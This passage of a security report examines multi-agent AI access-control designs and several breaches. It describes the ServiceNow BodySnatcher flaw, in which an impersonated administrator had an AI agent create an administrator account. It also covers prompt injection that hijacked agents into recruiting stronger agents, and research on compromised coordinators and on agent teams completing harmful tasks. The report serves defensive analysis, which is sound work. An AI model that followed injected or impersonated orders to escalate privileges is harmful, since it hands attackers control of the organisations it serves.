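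### Nine AI agents in place of a policy engine

Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, built a policy decision point out of nine AI agents. (Agent-ZTA is a different design, which covers delegation between agents.) Their testbed simulates a military coalition whose drones, ground sensors and command servers request read or write access to shared data. The language models are all in the decision point, not in these devices.

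An enforcement point at each network's gateway sends every request to a coordinating agent, which consults up to eight specialist agents. Three core agents check identity, check certificates and look for signs of attack, and any of them can refuse a request outright. If none does, the coordinator consults the supporting agents, which cover data-access policy, regulatory compliance, the condition of devices, activity logs and security alerts. Each specialist retrieves up to five relevant rules and returns a recommendation, along with a trust score and a confidence score, both between 0 and 1.

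The system then calculates an average of the trust scores, weighted by confidence:

T = Σ cᵢsᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here sᵢ is the trust score from specialist i, and cᵢ is its confidence. The request succeeds if T reaches the threshold for its destination, which is 0.85 for the classified network.

In the worked example from Roy and colleagues, a drone requests write access to that network. Four specialists respond with trust scores of 1.0 and confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. T is therefore 3.30 / 3.30 = 1.0, and the drone gets access. The confidences don't affect the result because all four scores are the same.

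The confidence values matter when the specialists disagree. Suppose the specialist that checks the drone's condition finds outdated software and gives a score of 0.4. If its confidence is still 0.70, T is 2.88 / 3.30, or about 0.87, and the drone gets access. If its confidence is 0.95, T is 2.98 / 3.55, or about 0.84, and the drone doesn't. The decision can depend on a language model's estimate of its own certainty, and Roy and colleagues report no test of how accurate those estimates are.

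### Errors in both directions

Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 synthetic requests, half of which it should have allowed. It decided 152 correctly (95%). It wrongly allowed three of the 80 bad requests (3.75%) and wrongly refused five of the 80 good ones (6.25%). The published grid of results doesn't quite match these totals, apparently because two of its cells are swapped.

The coordinator normally responds to a refusal by revoking the device's certificate and quarantining its session, so a wrong refusal can shut out a healthy device as well as delay work. At the same error rate, a fleet making 10,000 legitimate requests a day would have about 625 refused, and some healthy devices would lose their certificates.

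The researchers also wrote the same policies as fixed if-then rules, which decided all 160 requests correctly and took less than a millisecond on the request they timed. The AI agents took 46 to 134 seconds to make a complete decision. They all ran on one copy of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, without a graphics processor, and handled about one request every two minutes. Since the design rechecks each open session every ten minutes, the machine running them could keep up with only five or six sessions. Better hardware would make the system faster, and a newer model might make fewer errors, but the agents could at best match the rules' accuracy on this test.

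Roy and colleagues argue that AI agents can explain their decisions, adapt quickly to new policies and recognise attacks that no rule covers. Recognising such attacks would be the best reason to accept a slower and less accurate system, but the test provides no evidence that the agents can do it, because the fixed rules covered every bad request in the test.

### No test of an attack on the deciding agents

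Roy and colleagues did not test attacks on the deciding agents, leaving prompt injection, jailbreaking and poisoned memory for future work. They did test a drone that used a copy of another drone's certificate. According to the recorded results, the certificate specialist approved the request because the certificate was valid, but the identity specialist refused it because the certificate was already in use elsewhere. This supports having several checks, but it doesn't establish whether an attacker could manipulate them. The specialists' prompts include details of each request, so an attacker who can make requests could try to manipulate the specialists through those details.

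Roy and colleagues claim that a compromised agent can block access but can never grant it alone. This is roughly true of a specialist, as long as another specialist notices the problem, but not of the coordinator, which decides which agents to consult and issues the access tokens. The agents also share one model, so text that misleads one of them may mislead several. The system refuses a request if no core agent responds, but it can proceed with only one response, so a core agent that crashes can no longer block access.

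The same agents would be safer to use if fixed rules determined what was allowed and the AI could only add refusals. In this test, that arrangement would have wrongly allowed nothing, but the five wrong refusals would have remained.

### Why a hierarchy may absorb a faulty worker

In other experiments, a coordinator assigns work to a team of AI agents instead of granting them access. These experiments are still useful because they measure how much damage one bad agent can do and how the damage depends on that agent's position in the team.

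Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six existing systems, each organised in one of three ways. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents exchange messages as equals, and in a hierarchy, a higher-level agent oversees others that also talk among themselves. The researchers gave the teams tasks in coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, and made one agent faulty at a time by rewriting its instructions or inserting errors into its messages. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

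Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchies, 10.5% in the flat teams and 23.7% in the linear ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher-level agent, which receives several answers to the same subtask and can discard a bad one. In a linear team, a tester that receives one faulty program has nothing to compare it with. The comparison is rough, because the six systems differ in more than their structure. One linear and one flat system also did only coding, which may have widened the gap, because faulty agents caused the largest losses in coding (22.6%, against 4.7% in translation).

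Coordinators don't always compare answers, however. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that orchestrators accepted a single sub-agent's answer without cross-checking it in 78 recorded runs, 53.1% of those examined.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They left the agents intact but lost, delayed or damaged the messages between them. Hierarchies completed 3.2% of their tasks, about the same as linear teams (3.3%) and far less than flat teams (53.0%).

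The two rankings can be reconciled. In the flat design that Zhou and colleagues used, the worker's evidence had a second route to the agent making the final decision. Their hierarchy had one worker reporting to one supervisor, so the supervisor had no other answer to fall back on. Most of the faults in the main experiment affected the last handoff of evidence, which is where the second route helps. When the researchers disrupted earlier messages, the difference between the designs was less than 0.7 percentage points. A hierarchy therefore seems to absorb a fault only if the coordinator has a second source, such as another worker or another route for the same evidence.

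Switching to the flat design rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%.

Incomplete messages are a particular problem for a central decision-maker. When Zhou and colleagues removed part of the evidence from a message but left it readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning. A system that fails closed when contact is lost would not have stopped these runs, because the messages still arrived.

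### When the coordinator is faulty

Huang and colleagues never tested a faulty coordinator in a hierarchy. In one of their two hierarchies the faulty agent was a debater, and in the other it was a solver. They did test faulty task-givers in one flat and one linear team, using coding tasks:

| Team | Score with a faulty worker | Score with a faulty task-giver |
|---|---|---|
| Camel (flat) | 29.3 | 25.3 |
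| MetaGPT (linear) | 26.8 | 22.0 |

Both teams did worse when the task-giver was faulty. The differences are modest but fit the explanation that workers struggle to recognise a bad instruction when their role is to follow instructions. Adding workers to a hierarchy would give little protection, because they could all receive the same bad instruction and a faulty coordinator could ignore their answers.

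*MADBench* (2026) includes a compromised coordinator in teams of agents that debate before answering. The coordinator could easily override the debaters because it assigns the tasks, combines the answers and operates the tools that make changes. A compromised policy engine has much the same advantage over the enforcement points that apply its decisions.

Even a coordinator that nobody has compromised can make a team less safe. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful requests to 13 designs, including a single agent for comparison. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed:

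| Design | Browser tasks | Coding tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four agents as equals | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The coordinator was the riskiest team design for browser tasks but the safest for the other two kinds of task. Hagag and colleagues suggest that specialists often miss the harm because they are given only small steps of the task, while agents working as equals can see the whole request. Splitting up the work was more of a problem than having a coordinator. When the coordinator had only one agent for browser tasks, the team completed 5% of the harmful ones, half the rate of an agent working alone.

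The choice of model also made a large difference. When the researchers varied the agents' roles, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding ones. Qwen3-VL went from 9% as a single agent to 40% with a coordinator and two specialists. In all these tests, the attacker was a malicious user. Hagag and colleagues did not test a hostile agent inside the team or add separate guards, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-5.4 would resist a compromised coordinator.

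### The cost of suspicious agents

One defence against harmful instructions from a coordinator or another agent is to make every agent more cautious about following them. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this defence in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven AI agents and gave one agent a malicious instruction that could spread to the others and lead to an explosion.

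The researchers tried two kinds of defence and applied each to every agent. The first was a safety instruction. The second, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Passive versions taught the agent to refuse, while active versions also taught it to warn or restrain the others. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence. In separate trials, they measured cooperation by giving agents unusual but harmless requests.

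| Defence in every agent | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The security tax, the loss of cooperation that comes with added safety, was large for the instructions. With the active instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o avoided every explosion but accepted only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. An invoice agent that suspicious would probably refuse many legitimate payments. The vaccines didn't measurably reduce cooperation on average, so the tax isn't inevitable. But results varied by model. The passive vaccine didn't help GPT-4o mini, and both instructions made GPT-3.5 less safe.

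Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well a team works, and the attacks were simple. The researchers chose not to attack the laboratory's managing agent because of its authority over the others. The figures therefore apply to attacks that start with an ordinary worker, and the same defences may be less effective if the manager gives the malicious order. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still lists secure coordination without a loss of efficiency as an open problem.

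### Checking at the centre or in each agent

Huang and colleagues compared the two locations more directly. Their Challenger defence tells every agent to question the messages it receives. Their Inspector is one extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects them. The scores below are for a linear coding team that scored 76.2 without faults:

| Defence | Worker with rewritten instructions | Errors inserted into messages |
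|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger, in each agent | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector, at the centre | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Neither location was better in both cases, and combining them worked best. The Inspector adds a component that the whole team depends on, and Huang and colleagues did not test a faulty Inspector.

A central check can be a fixed rule instead of an AI model. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) give several workers the same subtask and use such a rule to choose among their answers. The rule converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how similar the answers are, and picks the one that agrees best with a large enough group of the others. It withstood every attack they tried, while attacks on existing methods succeeded up to 100% of the time. Because the rule is fixed, a persuasive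 answer can't change the procedure. But the rule relies on most of the workers being sound, and the six agencies' advice on approval by several agents has the same weakness. In these tests, the attacker controlled workers but never the manager that applies the rule.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) removes the manager. Each agent rates its neighbours' answers, filters out the low-rated ones, and refines its own. The method kept teams accurate on mathematics and common-sense questions where earlier methods collapsed, but the tests covered only networks of seven or nine agents and one kind of adversary. An overconfident agent with a wrong answer can also reject its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong. Greater protection requires more connections between agents, which increases computation and communication as the fleet grows.

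## The ServiceNow flaw: one secret shared by every customer

In October 2025 Aaron Costello, head of security research at AppOmni, found that an outsider could take over a company's ServiceNow system by impersonating an administrator and giving orders to an AI agent. The attacker needed only the administrator's email address and a secret that was the same for every customer. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). It affected language-model agents on a commercial platform, but no known attack has used it, so the evidence of what it could do comes from Costello's demonstration.

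### How chat messages reached the agents

Companies use ServiceNow to handle internal requests such as support tickets, equipment orders and password resets. About 23 million employees use its portal each month, according to ITPro's *ServiceNow wants agents working in every corner of your business*. Each customer has its own instance, a separate copy of the platform with its own users and data. ServiceNow hosts instances in its cloud, but some customers host their own.

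Virtual Agent is the platform's older chatbot. It identifies what a person wants and starts a matching "topic", a workflow that can do only what its developer built into it. Employees can also reach it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. These services send messages to one shared interface, so the platform has to establish which service sent each message and which person wrote it.

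A group of settings called a provider controls both checks. *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) explains that many providers authenticate the outside service with a fixed secret that belongs to the integration, not to any one user. A feature called auto-linking then matches the person in the chat to a ServiceNow account, and from then on the chatbot acts with that account's permissions. This is reasonable as long as outsiders don't learn the secret and someone has verified the identity of the person in the chat.

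ServiceNow later added Now Assist AI Agents, an application for running AI agents on the platform. It came with new providers that let outside agents send work to ServiceNow's own agents, and these providers reused the chatbot's fixed secrets and auto-linking.

### Three faults in a chain

The new providers used the same secret in every customer's instance, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it could send messages to the chatbot of any customer where these providers were active. Such a secret is hard to keep, since an administrator at one company could presumably find it in their own instance and use it against another company. The secret alone was of little use, because Virtual Agent still treated the sender as an unidentified outsider.

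The providers also linked accounts by email address alone. If a sender with the secret gave the email address of an existing account, the platform treated the rest of the conversation as coming from the account's owner. If each customer had had a different secret, an attacker would have needed to steal one to exploit this, and could then have impersonated only that customer's users.

Together, the shared secret and the email linking let an attacker write to a company's support staff in an administrator's name and ask for a new account. The attacker would not see the reply, because the platform sent replies to a preset address. Costello considers the risk from these two faults alone relatively minimal. That may understate the risk, since a busy support worker could well have done as asked, but the attacker would still have had to fool a person at each company.

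An AI agent removed that obstacle. ServiceNow shipped its AI application with an example, the Record Management agent, that could create records in any database table, including those for user accounts and administrator roles. Costello also found a hidden topic that let a user with the necessary permissions start any active agent from the chat interface, even one the company had never made available there. In the demonstration, an outsider posing as an administrator had the agent create a new administrator account and then logged in to it.

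Without the other two faults, an outsider could not have used the agent, because only a user with the right permissions could run it. Administrators can create accounts without it.

The agent asked for confirmation before each change, the kind of human approval the six cyber agencies recommend. This safeguard failed because the platform sent the question to the conversation the attacker had started, so the attacker could answer yes even without being able to see the question.

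### The missing checks

Zero trust requires separate evidence at each of these steps, and the platform accepted too little every time:

| Step | What the platform accepted | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| An outside service connects | A secret common to all customers | A short-lived credential unique to that customer and service |
| The platform identifies the person | The email address of an existing account | Proof that the sender controls the account |
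| An agent starts | The impersonated user's permissions | A check that the company had approved this agent for chat |
| The agent creates an administrator | A "yes" from the same conversation | Approval through a separate channel |

The platform checked the administrator's permissions instead of the attacker's before running the agent. The false identity turned the agent into a confused deputy, and strict limits on ordinary employees' accounts would not have helped.

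NIST's design also requires every route to a resource to pass through an enforcement point. ServiceNow's separate interface for outside agents required a ServiceNow account, but it only converted requests into the chatbot's format and passed them on. Requests sent through the chat interface could reach the same agents without that login.

Multi-factor login also failed, because it protects the login page and the attacker could become the administrator without going there. According to Costello, requiring company single sign-on for the new account would not have been enough either, because the attacker could have told the agent to permit direct logins or to open an interface that needed no login.

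Costello argues that requiring a second factor when accounts are linked would have stopped the attack. This seems right, because the attacker would have needed the administrator's phone or authenticator app as well as the email address. ServiceNow lets customers require a second factor for any provider, but changing the setting is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must also carry out the second-factor check.

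### What the AI agent added

Two of the three faults were ordinary authentication mistakes. Attackers exploited hard-coded keys in Gladinet's file-sharing products in December 2025, as Recorded Future's *December 2025 CVE Landscape* reports, and no AI agent was involved. *AuraForge* (2026) describes the other mistake, careless account linking, in Sentry, an error-monitoring service. When Sentry's code linked a company login to an existing account, it checked that the account was real but not that the person confirming the link owned it. When AI coding agents wrote that step for *AuraForge*, four of their solutions contained a similar mistake.

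Fixed secrets are also common in the tools that agents use. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. A static key is less dangerous when each customer has a different one.

The AI agent greatly increased the damage that these mistakes could do. A chatbot topic for ordering laptops can only order laptops. The Record Management agent could turn a plain-language request into a series of database changes, and it carried the results of each step into the next, so the attacker didn't need to see its replies. Costello told TechInformed that an attacker could do more at a company that had built more powerful agents. Unused agents were also a danger, because they could run as long as they were active.

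Another AppOmni finding, from late 2025, depended much more on AI. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* explains that a user with few privileges could plant instructions in a data field that a more privileged user's agent would later read. The hijacked agent could then recruit more powerful agents, because the default settings grouped agents into teams and let them find one another. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow called this behaviour an intentional design choice and updated its documentation, so customers had to change the settings themselves.

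In October 2026 ServiceNow (2026) announced AI Passport, which gives each agent its own signed credential listing what it may do. A passport that barred the Record Management agent from changing administrator roles would have blocked the last step of BodySnatcher. It would not have exposed the false administrator, because the passport identifies the agent and not the person giving it orders.

### Disclosure and the two accounts

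AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged it the same day. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the instances it hosts and emailed its customers. It published the flaw's official record on 12 January 2026, shortly before Costello's article appeared. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* gives no separate NIST score.

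ServiceNow states in the official record, hosted by MITRE (2026), that an outsider could impersonate a user and "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform". The statement is accurate, since administrators are entitled to create other administrators, but it leaves out the shared secret and how little the attacker needed. ServiceNow classified the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the agent better than it describes the two authentication faults.

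AppOmni calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". The company sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, so it benefits from alarm about them, and there is no agreed way to rank such flaws. Costello also told TechInformed that all customers were at risk because they all received the agent by default, while AppOmni's technical account limits the risk to instances with certain versions of the software and the new providers active. But AppOmni describes in detail how the attack worked, and ServiceNow's record confirms the impersonation.

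ServiceNow said in January that it knew of no exploitation. The US agency CISA also recorded none on 14 January, though it noted that an attack could be automated and give total control. Reports of attacks on ServiceNow later in 2026 concern other flaws. The lack of known exploitation is reassuring but not conclusive. Costello warns that the conversation logs don't show when someone has impersonated a user, so an investigator would have to look for indirect signs, such as an administrator working from an unfamiliar network address or a new account with an outside email address.

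### Patching from the centre

The shared platform gave many customers the same secret and the same powerful agent, but it also let ServiceNow remove them quickly. A week after AppOmni's report, the 30 October update reached most hosted instances, according to The Hacker News. ServiceNow replaced the secret and withdrew the Record Management agent, and AppOmni told cloud customers they didn't need to do anything.

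Self-hosted customers had to install the update themselves. The Stack reports that ServiceNow told Costello it had delayed the official record to give them time. Until January, the company's short advisory was available only through a customer portal. This gave customers more than ten weeks to update before the flaw became public, but an administrator who missed the email might not have known there was an update to install. After the disclosure, the UAE Cyber Security Council was still telling organisations to check their versions and update immediately.

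A later flaw in the same platform, CVE-2026-6875, is better evidence for central patching because attackers did exploit it. It let an outsider run code on an instance without logging in. Researchers at Searchlight Cyber reported it in early April 2026, and ServiceNow updated its hosted instances the next day, according to Help Net Security's *ServiceNow pre-auth RCE exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-6875)* (2026). Self-hosted customers got patches later, in mid-July according to Help Net Security or in June according to The Hacker News' *Critical ServiceNow AI Platform Flaw Exploited for Unauthenticated Code Execution* (2026).

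ServiceNow made the flaw public on 13 July, and the first attacks came four days later. By then the hosted instances had been protected for more than three months. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that the attacks involved instances it hosts. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security says in SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release* that many self-hosted systems take weeks to patch fully, which is too slow if attackers need only days.

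But central patching depends on the vendor acting quickly. In June 2026 ServiceNow fixed another flaw, which had let outsiders read data without logging in. According to SC Media's *ServiceNow says security researchers, not hackers, accessed data*, researchers had reported similar bugs on 22 April, 44 days before the fix, and someone began using the flaw on 2 June. ServiceNow attributes the activity to security researchers and customers testing their own systems. AppOmni's security chief, Cory Michal, was more cautious, because at least one of the systems involved also appeared to have targeted other companies' cloud platforms. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out that hosted customers could not fix the flaw themselves.

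A vendor's patch also doesn't cover the agents that customers build. A company could recreate BodySnatcher by building an agent with broad database access and a chat integration that links accounts insecurely. AppOmni recommends reviewing every agent before deployment and switching off unused ones. ServiceNow's console flags agents idle for more than 90 days, but each customer has to decide whether to disable them.

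## Salesloft Drift and ConnectWise: one vendor holding many customers' credentials

No attacker is known to have used the secret that ServiceNow's customers shared. But attackers did use credentials held by two other suppliers, Salesloft in August 2025 and ConnectWise in October 2026, to reach hundreds of organisations each time. The Salesloft intruder used tokens stored by the company's AI chat agent and didn't need to hijack the agent's model. ConnectWise's product was ordinary backup software, and it was the attackers who used AI agents.

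### The tokens behind a chat agent

Salesloft's chat agent, Drift, connects to the systems where its customers keep their sales records, most often Salesforce. Each company approved the connection through OAuth, and Drift stored the resulting tokens so that it could keep its access without anyone logging in. These tokens included refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Salesloft therefore held working credentials for every company that connected Drift.

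An intruder obtained these tokens and used them from 8 August 2025 or earlier until at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the breach, describes large exports of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder queried user lists, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues think these credentials were the main target. If an employee had pasted a cloud key into a support case, the intruder could use it to enter systems that had never been connected to Drift.

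Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data.

Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, according to the security company Field Effect. The next day, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Customers didn't have to act, as with ServiceNow's patches for hosted instances, but the revocation came 12 days after the first known misuse of the tokens.

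It was also incomplete. Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, which had apparently stayed valid for eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

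### One backup application in many tenants

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, the outside firms that run IT for smaller companies. Its Cloud Backup service, formerly SkyKick, copies clients' email, files and Teams chats so that clients can recover them after an accident or attack. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that an administrator at each client approves broad permissions for the application in Entra ID. The application then has a service principal in that client's tenant and can read and write data without anyone signing in.

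A single application credential works in every tenant that has approved the application. Datadog had demonstrated this weakness in Microsoft's agent blueprints four months earlier. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports that Huntress, a security company that monitors many of the affected tenants, found that the credential was stored in ConnectWise's own Microsoft tenant, so no customer could have leaked it.

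On 15 October the attackers signed in as the backup application in one tenant after another, a few seconds apart, for more than two hours. The published counts measure different things:

| Count | Source of the data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 162 tenants | Huntress, 16 October | Confirmed unauthorised sign-ins |
| Almost 1,000 tenants | Huntress, a few days later | Sign-in activity from the attackers' address, successful in more than 300 |
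| More than 2,250 tenants | Microsoft, 21 October | Attempted sign-ins |

None of these is a count of stolen data. In the one audit log it examined in detail, Huntress found no sign that the attackers had opened mail or files, but some directory queries leave no record. When Microsoft published its findings, it was still unclear how the attackers had obtained the credentials, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

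About two and a half hours before the main sweep, a different ConnectWise application in one tenant made itself a Global Administrator and added credentials, valid until 2028, to two other applications, one of which was Huntress's own security product. This took about five minutes. Huntress didn't establish that the same attacker was responsible.

ConnectWise's applications also gave themselves administrator roles in roughly 50 other organisations. Huntress thinks this was probably ConnectWise's normal automation. If so, customers would have had trouble telling an attack from the software's normal behaviour.

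### What the attackers' AI contributed

Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state (*AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise*, 2026). ConnectWise agreed, but China's embassy in Washington rejected the attribution (Singh, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, 2026). The group used ARTEX, an open-source tool in which a team of AI agents carries out a penetration test. The tool works with any model and needs little human direction.

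After signing in, the agents explored some customers' directories, changed applications' credentials and altered privileged roles, according to passages of Microsoft's report quoted by Kapko (2026) in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. Greig (2026) adds in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that the wider campaign several times went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, though most of its targeting failed.

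The most widely repeated figure, 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, was the peak rate of an earlier attempt to guess passwords at eight organisations, which produced more than 151,000 failures and no successes. Microsoft also gives this rate for the 2,250 tenants, in a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. At that rate, one attempt per tenant would have taken less than a minute in total, but Huntress recorded sign-ins over more than two hours. The fastest burst Tom's Hardware reports with the stolen credentials was just over 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, or more than 50 a minute.

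An ordinary script could do that. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes scripted tools steered by an operator and concludes that its data are consistent with Microsoft's account. AI agents were probably more useful after the sign-in, because each tenant has different roles and applications and the attacker has to work out which ones matter.

The AI could not replace the stolen credential. In a separate wave, the attackers tried to break into 16 tenants in fields such as national security and critical minerals. All the attempts failed, mainly because most of these organisations didn't use ConnectWise, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*.

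### Shutting down the service

ConnectWise shut off Cloud Backup's access at 05:00 UTC on 17 October, almost 47 hours after the main sweep began. According to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*, about eight hours later it also suspended SaaS Security (a monitoring service) and Cloud Management (which handles users and licences). In all, it disabled seven application identities.

The shutdown left customers unable to make or restore backups, which companies rely on after an attack, until Cloud Backup returned on 28 October. ConnectWise's technology chief, David Raissipour, told Kovar (2026, *ConnectWise CTO*) that more than 2,300 of the company's partners lost the service. ConnectWise replaced all its service keys and registered the application again with Microsoft, which took a couple of days longer than expected because Microsoft wanted to rule out an impostor. Customers then had to approve the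 new application.

Turning off the old application didn't undo changes that attackers had made inside customers' tenants. A credential planted on another application would keep working. ConnectWise couldn't see into those tenants, so each customer or its service provider had to check for such changes. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* recommends that customers rehearse this check by disconnecting a supplier and testing whether any tokens, new credentials or roles still work. The exercise would cause some downtime, but it would also show which of the customer's own operations stop without the supplier.

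### Why the requests looked legitimate

In both breaches, the customer's system received a valid credential for an application the customer had approved, and a request for data that application was allowed to read. Such a request would pass both identity and permission checks. Multi-factor login didn't help in the ConnectWise case because no person was signing in, as Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*.

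The context was more suspicious. Cloud Backup normally connected from private addresses inside Microsoft's Azure cloud, but the attackers signed in from a commercial hosting company. Some of the requests with Drift's tokens came through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. A contextual policy engine could have refused these sign-ins and requests or raised an alert. Huntress noticed the unusual address the day after the sweep, when the attackers had already accessed its customers' tenants.

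### Which remedies would have worked

The table assumes that each remedy had been in place beforehand and that the attackers had otherwise behaved as they did.

| Remedy | Drift | ConnectWise |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens bound to a key | Stopped, if the intruder couldn't also use the key | Little effect, because the attackers could sign in as the application |
| Short lifetimes | Limited, if refresh tokens also expired | Little effect on a two-hour sweep |
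| Narrow scopes | Limited | Limited, and could have prevented changes to roles and credentials |
| Network restrictions | Probably stopped | Probably stopped the main sweep |
| A separate key for each customer | Little effect, because each customer already had its own tokens | Limited, if ConnectWise had stored the keys separately |
| Customer-held keys | Stopped theft from a central store | Stopped theft from a central store |

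**Tokens can be bound to a key**, as in Google's design for agents, so that a copied token is useless without the matching private key. The authorisation server records a fingerprint of the client's public key in the token. With each request, the client proves that it has the private key, either by signing a fresh message or through mutual TLS. The resource checks the proof against the fingerprint.

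This would have stopped the Drift theft if Salesloft had kept the private key in hardware that signs messages but never releases the key. If the key had been in a file beside the tokens, the intruder could probably have taken both. Refresh tokens would have needed the same protection.

Binding tokens to a key protects much less against an attacker who has the application's own credential, because they can request new tokens and bind them to a key they control. The ConnectWise attackers used a client assertion, which is normally a short statement signed with the application's private key, so they had probably copied that key or found a way to sign with it. Storing the key in hardware would have prevented copying, but an intruder inside ConnectWise's systems might still have been able to use it there.

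**Short lifetimes.** One-hour access tokens would not have shortened the attacker's ten days of access to Drift's customers while the refresh tokens still worked. Refresh tokens that expired after a day would have shortened it, but customers would have had to approve Drift again every day. At ConnectWise, the attacker needed only a few seconds in each tenant to sign in. Limiting the lifetime of new credentials would have helped afterwards, because those the attacker planted in one tenant would have expired before 2028.

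**Narrow scopes.** Drift's email access gives some evidence that limiting scope works. The intruder could reach only the Google Workspace accounts that someone had connected to Drift. In Salesforce, withholding support cases from an agent that didn't need them would have protected any passwords in those cases.

A backup service is harder to restrict because it needs read access to copy data and write access to restore it. But it rarely needs to do both at once. A read-only identity could make the nightly copies, and the customer could activate a second identity with write access to restore data. Cloud Backup also had permission to change the directory, according to Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk*. Removing that permission would have left mail and files exposed but made it harder for an intruder to create a way back in.

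**Network restrictions.** If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would have refused the requests that came through Tor. A similar rule would have blocked the ConnectWise sign-ins from the hosting company. Customers could not have enforced that rule through Microsoft's Conditional Access, because its policies for software identities don't cover outside vendors' multi-tenant applications, so the vendor or the platform would have had to apply it. Such rules would not have stopped an attacker working from inside the vendor's own network.

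**A separate key for each customer.** Separate keys would have contained the ServiceNow flaw, but they were not enough in the Drift breach. Each Drift customer had its own tokens, and the intruder still obtained enough of them to put more than 700 organisations at risk. Commvault, another backup company, had a similar problem a few months earlier. The US agency CISA warned that attackers may have obtained the secrets Commvault stored for its customers' Microsoft 365 applications, according to HS Today's *CISA Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s Cloud Application*. Separate keys limit the damage only if one break-in doesn't expose them all. They also let a vendor disconnect one customer without interrupting the others.

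**Customer-held keys.** The customer could keep the private key in its own environment and sign the vendor's requests there. An intruder at the vendor would then have no keys to copy. The intruder could still send requests through the vendor's live service, and a customer system that signed everything automatically would approve them, so the customer would need its own limits on request volume and destination. Many of ConnectWise's end customers hire a service provider because they don't want to run such systems. If the provider held their keys, a break-in at the provider could expose all of its clients, but not those of other providers.

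## The Stryker attack: one console, tens of thousands of devices

The ConnectWise attackers used a supplier's credential to enter other companies' systems. On 11 March 2026, an intruder at Stryker, a medical equipment maker based in Michigan, reportedly used the company's own management console to erase its laptops, phones and, according to the attackers, servers. None of these devices were AI agents, but the attack illustrates the damage a genuine management command can do when an intruder issues it.

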